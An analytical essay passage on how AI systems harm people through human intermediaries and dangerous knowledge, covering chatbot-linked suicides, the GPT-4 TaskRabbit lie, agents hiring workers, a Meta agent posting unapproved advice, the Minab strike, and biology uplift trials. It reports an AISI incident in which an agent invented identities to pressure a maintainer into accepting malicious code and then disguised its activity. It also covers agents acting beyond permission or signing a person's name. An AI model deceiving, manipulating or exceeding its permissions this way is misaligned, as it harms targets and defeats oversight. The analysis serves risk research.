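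These are all allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't prove any of them. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families in San Francisco still didn't know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Why causation is hard to show

The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths among them each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have talked to it about their despair shortly before they died, so a few distressing conversations followed by deaths are to be expected, whether or not the conversations contributed.

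Comparing people who discuss suicide with a chatbot to those who don't wouldn't solve the problem. The first group would have more deaths even if the chatbot helped them, just as hospital patients die more often than people who stay at home.

National statistics are too crude to show much about whether ChatGPT affects suicide. If it raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year, a change that would be hard to detect among everything else that affects suicide rates. A randomised trial with a good chance of detecting even a 10% increase would need about 18 million people in each group for a year, and it would be unethical to give one group a chatbot that the researchers believed to be dangerous.

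A court, by contrast, needs to decide only what contributed to one death. It may have a complete record of what the chatbot wrote and when, which is rarely available for conversations with friends. The record is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed if the chatbot introduced an idea than if it repeated one, and stronger still if the person's plans changed soon afterwards. A count of words such as "flourishing" doesn't show whether either of these happened. Even a complete record can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

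Courts have blamed deaths on what someone said from a distance. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text message and phone, to kill himself. She was miles away when he died. The judge relied mainly on what she told him by phone, so the case isn't a perfect precedent for a chatbot. But she had no more direct access to his surroundings than a text-only system would.

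The main uncertainty about chatbots is therefore how often they do this kind of harm. If ChatGPT contributed to the death of only one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be about 600 deaths a year. It would prevent about ten times as many if it saved one in 10,000. Nobody knows either rate. Even a chatbot that saved far more people than it harmed would disprove the claim that a system without direct access can't hurt anyone.

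## People who carry out what a system says

A courier will deliver a parcel without knowing what is in it or why the sender wants it delivered. Much of working life is like this, so an AI system can get people to do things without first changing their opinions, as the chatbots in the persuasion experiments did. All it needs is a human intermediary, a person whose own action turns the system's output into an effect. There are at least four kinds:

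- An unwitting helper doesn't know what their action will bring about. Someone who approves a change to a program because it looks harmless may be one.
- A paid worker knows what the task is and does it for the money, often without knowing its purpose.
- A professional who relies on advice has a goal of their own, such as fixing a server or treating a patient, and uses the system's answer along the way.
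- A willing accomplice knows what the result will be, and wants it or at least accepts it.

Of these four kinds of people, only the accomplice has to be convinced of anything. The kinds overlap, because a paid worker who doesn't know the purpose of a job may also be an unwitting helper.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI hiring somebody comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, asked the model whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI published an excerpt, and many people thought it showed that the model had decided to trick a human into helping it.

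ARC Evals, the team that ran the test and later became METR, published a fuller account in *The TaskRabbit example*. The team told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The team also gave the model a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it.

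The worker opened the account, but the model got another puzzle when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate this one to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to him. He solved the puzzle, but the website showed another. Before the model sent him that one, he asked his question about robots. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It gave him the excuse and sent the puzzle. He solved it, but it had expired by the time the model submitted the answer.

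Hiring someone was the researchers' idea, but the model came up with the lie. The lie mattered less than its fame suggests, because the worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle, for an offer of $20, before he asked anything. One worker is very little evidence about people in general, but the case does show how ordinary the transaction was, since he thought somebody called Mary wanted help with a website.

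### Agents as employers

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman launched so that AI agents could hire people without a researcher in between. Agents can post jobs through software, and the site holds the payment until the work is done. By December, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles under the slogan "Give your AI a body."

However, a profile is only an offer to work, and there are far fewer jobs than profiles. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every listing they could see on 20 February, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. They found 303 listings, 99 of which had arrived through software channels rather than the ordinary web page. There were therefore about 5,400 registered workers for each job that an agent might have posted.

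The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers in total, because some sought hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar give two conflicting figures for how many of those places employers had filled, both below 3%. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

The market was still small at the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings, all but one on RentAHuman. After removing advertisements and similar posts, YeckehZaare counted 779 as real tasks. Only 72 of these labelled the employer as an agent or bot, and they came from 20 displayed names. Employers had already cancelled more than half of the 779.

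The public listings don't show how many jobs an AI commissioned on its own, and the true number could be well below either 99 or 72. The posting method doesn't reliably identify the poster, because people can post through software and bots can use an ordinary web page. Users or the platform supply the labels, and in February 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including ones that arrived through software. Workers have no reliable way to find out who or what is hiring them.

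Some of the jobs appear to have been posted by agents. An account called Clawdia posted a job for someone to hand a specific item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another system posted jobs asking people to phone a public library and send the answers to an address that only software would read. A third wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

YeckehZaare found that 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label involved doing something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. Agents may mostly hire people for what software can't do, which would explain the difference. But this is only a hypothesis, because 30 of the 72 listings were research fieldwork and a handful of employers could account for the whole difference.

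Low demand is only weakly reassuring, because applicants seem plentiful, even for dubious work. One employer wanted somebody to pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings and required "discretion". A related listing drew 72 applications. Applying for a job is easier than doing it, and some applicants might have withdrawn once they understood the work. A human fraudster could also have posted the same advertisement.

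An agent can also get people to work for it without paying them. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes a trial in which the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. When they asked it to report a pothole, it sent a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. MPs' offices routinely deal with letters from constituents, so a letter like this can create work for their staff.

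Cass did much worse with people who had no duty to respond. Fry's team told it they would delete it unless its online shop sold a mug by nine in the morning. It appealed to a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the Science Museum, but sold nothing. It had also failed to buy 50 paperclips because it couldn't get past a website's bot checks, which a paid worker could have done in a few minutes.

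### Advice at work

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal documents. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view, according to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

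A spokesperson defended the agent by saying that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have avoided the problem. This may all be true, but a text-only system can cause a data breach in just this way, when someone acts on its answer without enough checking.

The agent had direct access to the forum, which removed one human check, because the engineer running the agent might have spotted the mistake before posting. But the agent had no access to the permissions that exposed the data. If the engineer had pasted the same wrong answer into the forum by hand, the second employee could still have followed it.

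People tend to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence or their own judgement contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI and were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

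These figures give a rough idea of *c*, the share of bad outputs that a person catches. If *c* is 0.2, removing the person makes damaging outputs only 1.25 times as common. If it is 0.46, they become about 1.85 times as common. These catch rates are low for people with years of medical training. The test probably understates how well radiologists do in practice, because it counted any rating but the correct one as a mistake, and some of those mistakes wouldn't have changed a patient's treatment.

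Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered checking AI output. The researchers gave them six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

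People can also trust a machine too little. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they report that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly, while those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short course may therefore not be enough to make an organisation's human checks reliable.

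### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports these findings and what was known by late October, when the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry. Accounts of AI's part in the strike therefore rely on unnamed officials.

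The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and some analysts had noticed them. But *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that nobody updated the main targeting database. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine cites reports that one analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019, and says the military still kept revalidating the school as a target.

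Citing senior officials, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Bloomberg's sources say the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day. They also say that Maven had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

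The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who were working from outdated information. I don't think the two accounts conflict as much as that headline suggests, since both trace the strike to a false record that people had failed to correct. They differ on whether Maven made people less likely to catch the mistake. Planners drawing up the list by hand from the same database might well have included the school. They would have had more time to compare old and new photographs, but nobody outside the inquiry can say whether they would have used it.

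On the public evidence, language models had at most an indirect part in the mistake. Claude works with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Maven's record at recognising objects doesn't explain the mistake either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the building at Minab was exactly where the record placed it, and only the description was wrong.

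If Bloomberg's sources are right, a system that could only recommend targets contributed to more than 150 deaths. The people who approved the strike only had to believe an entry in a list, as they had presumably believed many others that day, and no one had to persuade them that bombing a school was acceptable.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get an unwitting helper to approve malicious code, and he refused. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what happened. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

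In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The code of such projects is public and outsiders can propose changes, but a maintainer has to approve each one. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

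This agent had direct access to the internet and could open accounts and send messages without anyone's approval, but it still needed a person for the most important step. Unlike the employee at Meta, the maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of what he was reading, because reviewing strangers' code is part of his job. AISI credits human judgement and standard good practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases they were only narrowly avoided.

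The conditions were unusual, as AISI acknowledges. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where a solution within the rules was possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident.

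AISI also couldn't be certain whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people or believed it was in a fictional test, and early analysis gave mixed results. The maintainer had to judge the same code either way.

### How many people an AI would have to ask

One maintainer's refusal protects one project, and an agent can ask many people. Suppose 1% of the people it asks will do what it wants, and each decides independently. The chance that they all refuse is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of people asked. For 100 people, that is 37%. For 500, it is 0.7%, so the agent would almost certainly find at least one person to help.

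But some people will report the request. If 2% do, the chance that none of the 500 reports it is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 0.004%, so discovery is even more likely than success.

It matters whether the agent finds help before someone reports its request. Suppose it asks one person at a time and has to stop at the first report. Of the people who either help or report the request, one in three helps, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of finding a helper in time. If it needs three helpers, the chance falls to one in 27, or less than 4%. But if only one person in a thousand reports the request, the agent has a 91% chance of finding one helper in time and a 75% chance of finding three.

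In real life, a report stops nothing unless someone reads it, believes it and acts on it before the helper finishes. The TaskRabbit worker opened the account about 15 minutes after saying hello. In Spokane, a driver's warning about the faulty maps reached a dispatcher hours before the bus hit the viaduct. People's decisions also aren't independent, since one public warning can put everyone else on guard, and a platform can block an account before it reaches a second victim.

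The percentages are invented, and the real ones must depend heavily on the request. A stranger who invites people to join a plot against humanity will get very few helpers, and many people will report the invitation. Lee's argument that an AI would struggle to keep its helpers quiet is strong in that case. But hardly anybody would report a request to phone a library and ask about its opening hours, and helpers who don't know they are part of a plan can't reveal it.

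People who unknowingly help an AI agent are useful to it only as long as each job looks innocent. An agent could hire one person to buy a phone and another to post a parcel, and neither would need to know about the other. It would be much harder to disguise a job that is alarming in itself, or one that only a specialist can do, because the specialist is likely to recognise it. Unwitting help therefore seems a more plausible route to fraud, theft and spying than to a catastrophe. The main exception would be a plan in which the alarming step was small enough for one careless or dishonest expert to carry out.

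A willing accomplice could take that step knowingly, but there is little evidence that AI systems can recruit someone who had no prior intent. In the clearest cases, the person brought the plan to the chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, a motive that did not come from the chatbot. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023.

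### When a free act breaks the chain

Meta's spokesperson said, in effect, that the employee, not the agent, caused the data exposure. Courts have long had to decide when one person's act cancels another's responsibility. In the classic account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a later act normally breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person acting intends the result. Lawyers call this a new intervening act.

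The House of Lords applied the idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an adult who knew what he was taking and chose to take it.

The chain of causation usually holds if the later act was not free or not informed. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on a shelf, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder. Under this doctrine, called innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves.

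An unwitting helper therefore doesn't break the chain of causation, and neither does a paid worker who doesn't know what the job is for. A willing accomplice normally does, although the law can still punish whoever helped or encouraged the crime. Michelle Carter's conviction is less of an exception than it looks, because Massachusetts's highest court upheld it on the reasoning that her pressure had overpowered her boyfriend's will to live, so his suicide was not fully free.

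Responsibility is harder to assign when professionals rely on advice. The Meta employee acted freely but on false information, and didn't intend to expose anyone's data, so under Hart and Honoré's test they would not bear all of the responsibility. Courts often divide responsibility when two people have been careless, and treat the second person's carelessness as breaking the chain of causation only when it is extreme.

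Even a deliberate crime by someone else doesn't always break the chain of causation. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's front door unlocked when he went out, and a thief stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because he should have guarded against thieves. A court might one day reason the same way about an AI company that neglected safeguards against criminal users.

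These doctrines determine who should answer for a harm, not whether an AI system is dangerous. A safety engineer wants to know what would have prevented the harm. A court can hold a bomber solely responsible for a bombing even if it would never have happened without a chatbot's instructions.

Innocent agency requires a guilty person at the start of the chain. The older cases had one, but an AI system is not a person that a court can convict. If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been an innocent agent with no culprit behind him, because nobody at AISI wanted the attack. A court would have had to ask whether the people who built or ran the agent had been careless. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that there is "no choice but to develop a system of accountability" for what agents do, since people create them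 and give them their tasks.

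## Dangerous knowledge

Some people who want to do serious harm don't know how. An AI system could teach them through a chat window, contributing to the harm without having to persuade, hire or deceive anybody.

A human check gives no protection when the person checking the AI's output is an attacker. A programmer who spots a faulty command and a nurse who doubts an alert both want to avoid harm, so the more they know, the safer other people are. An attacker could also refuse to act on the output but doesn't want to, and one who knows more is more likely to correct a mistake that would have ruined the attack.

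### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excludes false information, which does harm in more obvious ways, and commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. A delete command inside a tool call is therefore not an information hazard, because the harm comes from a computer executing it, not from anyone learning something.

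Bostrom calls specific dangerous details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. He gives the example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many public facts are dangerous.

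Noah Smith argued in 2023 that a chatbot could only repeat what a determined search would find. Attention hazards are a problem for this argument. Bostrom points out that an attacker has countless methods to choose from, so narrowing the choice helps even if every method is already in a library. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, which a library can't. Smith could still be right that the help is small, but that depends on how well chatbots narrow the choice and answer questions compared with a search engine.

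*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an early demonstration of how AI can produce dangerous knowledge. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took software that designed medicines, not a chatbot, and had it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and the toxicity scores were only predictions. The experiment showed that software could suggest dangerous molecules very quickly, but turning one into a weapon would take much more work.

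### Measuring the help

Uplift is how much more likely someone is to succeed at a task with AI help than with the best other help available. If their chance of success is *p*₀ with that other help and *p*₁ with AI, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead, which can be large even when the difference is small.

Suppose an attack has three stages. A novice has a 10% chance of getting the materials and a laboratory, then a 5% chance of making the weapon, then a 20% chance of using it before anyone intervenes. (I have invented these numbers.) The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If a chatbot raises the chance at the second stage from 5% to 15%, the total triples to 0.3%, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points. If a thousand novices tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to three.

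A trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, even if it were ethical to run one. Researchers therefore test single stages of an attack, where success is more common, and use harmless substitutes or written plans. They then have to guess how the results would apply to a real attack.

They also have to choose what to compare the AI with. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This seems sensible, because if every company compared its new model with its rivals' latest chatbots, each could truthfully report almost no uplift even if AI as a whole was helping novices a great deal.

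### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology.

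The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

But so few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Biologists and expert forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. They underestimated how hard the work was and probably overestimated how much the models would help.

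There were smaller signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and typically did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

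Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense, because it is hard to learn from text what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

AI seems to help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Four of the eight sets of tasks had expert scores, and on three of those four, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

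The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) similarly found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. These studies differed in their participants and tasks, so comparing 4.16 with 1.4 doesn't measure exactly how much hands-on skill matters. But the comparison suggests that a model's written answers help people more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

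### Newer models and trained biologists

Until recently, the companies themselves rarely ran trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven AI companies and found one such trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. Anthropic later explained that it had released that model with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

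Anthropic describes two of its 2026 trials with trained biologists in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published alongside the model. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise spent up to 16 hours writing a complete protocol for making a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

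The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two.

One critical mistake is enough to make a protocol fail, so all of these would have failed and, strictly speaking, the uplift in the chance of success was zero. But a plan with four fatal mistakes is probably closer to working than one with seven, and an expert might find and fix the last few. The trial was also small and its results were noisy. Biologists who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those who used its successor, Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three to do their 16 hours of work. Anthropic adds that experts would find even a perfect protocol for this virus difficult to carry out.

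In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases, the model developed a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. A chatbot would be an attention hazard if it could pick out the few promising methods from the many bad ones, and this model wasn't good at that.

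By September 2026, models were helping generalists do specialists' work, at least when the work was writing a plan. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave teams of biologists and experts in using AI 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise can't measure how much the model helped.

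### What the companies concluded

Anthropic distinguishes between help with known weapons and help with new ones that could be far worse. It treats its recent leading models as capable of helping with known weapons because it can't be sure that they aren't. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

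Anthropic reached the same overall verdict on Mythos 5.1. The biologists who tested the model typically said it saved an expert meaningful time, but none rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. It produced few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would notice, including some figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans, so the model's unreliability protects the public best against novices.

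*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this verdict depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next model, released in November, didn't cross the threshold for new weapons either, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

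OpenAI has also been cautious. Since July 2025, it has treated its leading models as "High" in biological capability, meaning that they could give novices meaningful help with known threats. It did this without definitive evidence that they could, and it kept the rating in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra warns mainly about hacking, the first area in which an OpenAI model has reached the company's "Critical" level.

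A company that treats a model as dangerous because it can't prove otherwise has not shown that the model would enable an attack. But both companies are describing a risk from what their models could teach someone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. There would be little point in requiring researchers to apply before they can ask a model questions if only its direct access to the world mattered.

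### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Several people have allegedly consulted ChatGPT before attacking others. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor made a similar claim in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

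The AI Incident Database has similar records. Atherton lists a stabbing in May 2025 that injured three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and says the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. In another record, a teenager in Israel allegedly asked ChatGPT how to carry out an attack before trying to stab a police officer.

According to Atherton's summary of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, violent conversations with ChatGPT had been flagged, but OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police. Nothing in the summary suggests that the chatbot taught the attacker anything.

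I doubt that knowledge from a chatbot helped much in any of these cases. People shot and stabbed each other long before chatbots existed, and most people aren't held back by not knowing how. As with suicides, some of ChatGPT's many users would have carried out attacks anyway. ChatGPT could still have contributed by encouraging an attacker or helping to turn a vague wish into a plan, and the Florida lawsuits allege both. Knowledge matters much more for a weapon that is hard to make.

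### Materials, equipment and hands

Someone who believes the access claim can reasonably reply that knowing how to make a weapon is very different from making one. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on experience, and a chatbot can't supply any of them.

The evidence mostly supports this. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, and about 94% of them still didn't finish the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to find the materials and set up the laboratory, which the trial left out. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, so a supplier may refuse the attacker's order. Anthropic tests whether its models can defeat this screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for only one of ten viruses, though Anthropic now doubts that the test is a good guide to what would work in practice.

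However, a bottleneck at one stage doesn't cancel a chatbot's help at another. In the invented example, the novice has only a 10% chance of getting the materials and a laboratory, so even a chatbot that made the second stage certain to succeed could raise the chance of a successful attack only to 2%. That is still twenty times the original 0.1%.

The bottleneck also does nothing to stop people who already have a laboratory. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance that a trained scientist with the materials and equipment can make the weapon from 40% to 60%. If the scientist, like the novice, has a 20% chance of using it before anyone intervenes, their overall chance of success rises from 8% to 12%. That is only 1.5 times as high as before, compared with three times for the novice, but the increase of four percentage points is twenty times the novice's. If there are fewer than twenty such novices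 for every such scientist, most of the added danger comes from the scientists.

Such users aren't purely hypothetical. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong's (2026) *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* notes that those blocked included state-backed research groups. The word "could" matters because the same work can have an innocent purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom. It warns that sophisticated attackers use this ambiguity to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

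So the reply shows only that somebody, not necessarily the AI, must have access to the physical world, which is true of any weapon. The scientist in the example already has the laboratory, and so gains four percentage points from a model that only answers questions.

Direct access would make more difference to the novice. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. A model that could run an automated laboratory might do the work that the trial's participants couldn't. This is close to what Smith now fears most. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies watch for signs that bottlenecks such as laboratory work are easing, instead of waiting for a model to cross a final threshold.

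The need for materials and practical skill also protects people only from physical weapons. An attacker who wants malicious software can copy it from the chat window and run it.

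## Code and data that others run

The line between speech and action is hardest to draw for code. A model writes code as text, but the text becomes an action when a computer runs it, as with the faulty delete command. People often run code they have never read. Hardly anyone who opens a banking app, for example, has seen any of its code.

Most people who use AI to write code aren't attackers and want it to work properly, so their checks ought to be worth something.

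### From a suggestion to a running system

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a chatbot for some code that checks customers' passwords. It usually passes through four stages before it does anything:

1. The programmer reads the code and pastes it into the bank's software. They may skim it, or not know enough to spot a mistake.
2. Automated tests run it. These mostly confirm that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, not that a clever attacker will fail.
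3. The programmer submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague reviews it if they have time, or leaves the job to another AI.
4. Somebody merges the change, meaning that they accept it, and the bank's servers begin to run it.

Once approved, the code runs every time a customer logs in, without anyone deciding each time whether it should. The chatbot had no direct access to the bank, but that one approval gave its output much the same effect. The newsletter subscribers who let a broker trade for them also agreed only once.

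### How much people read

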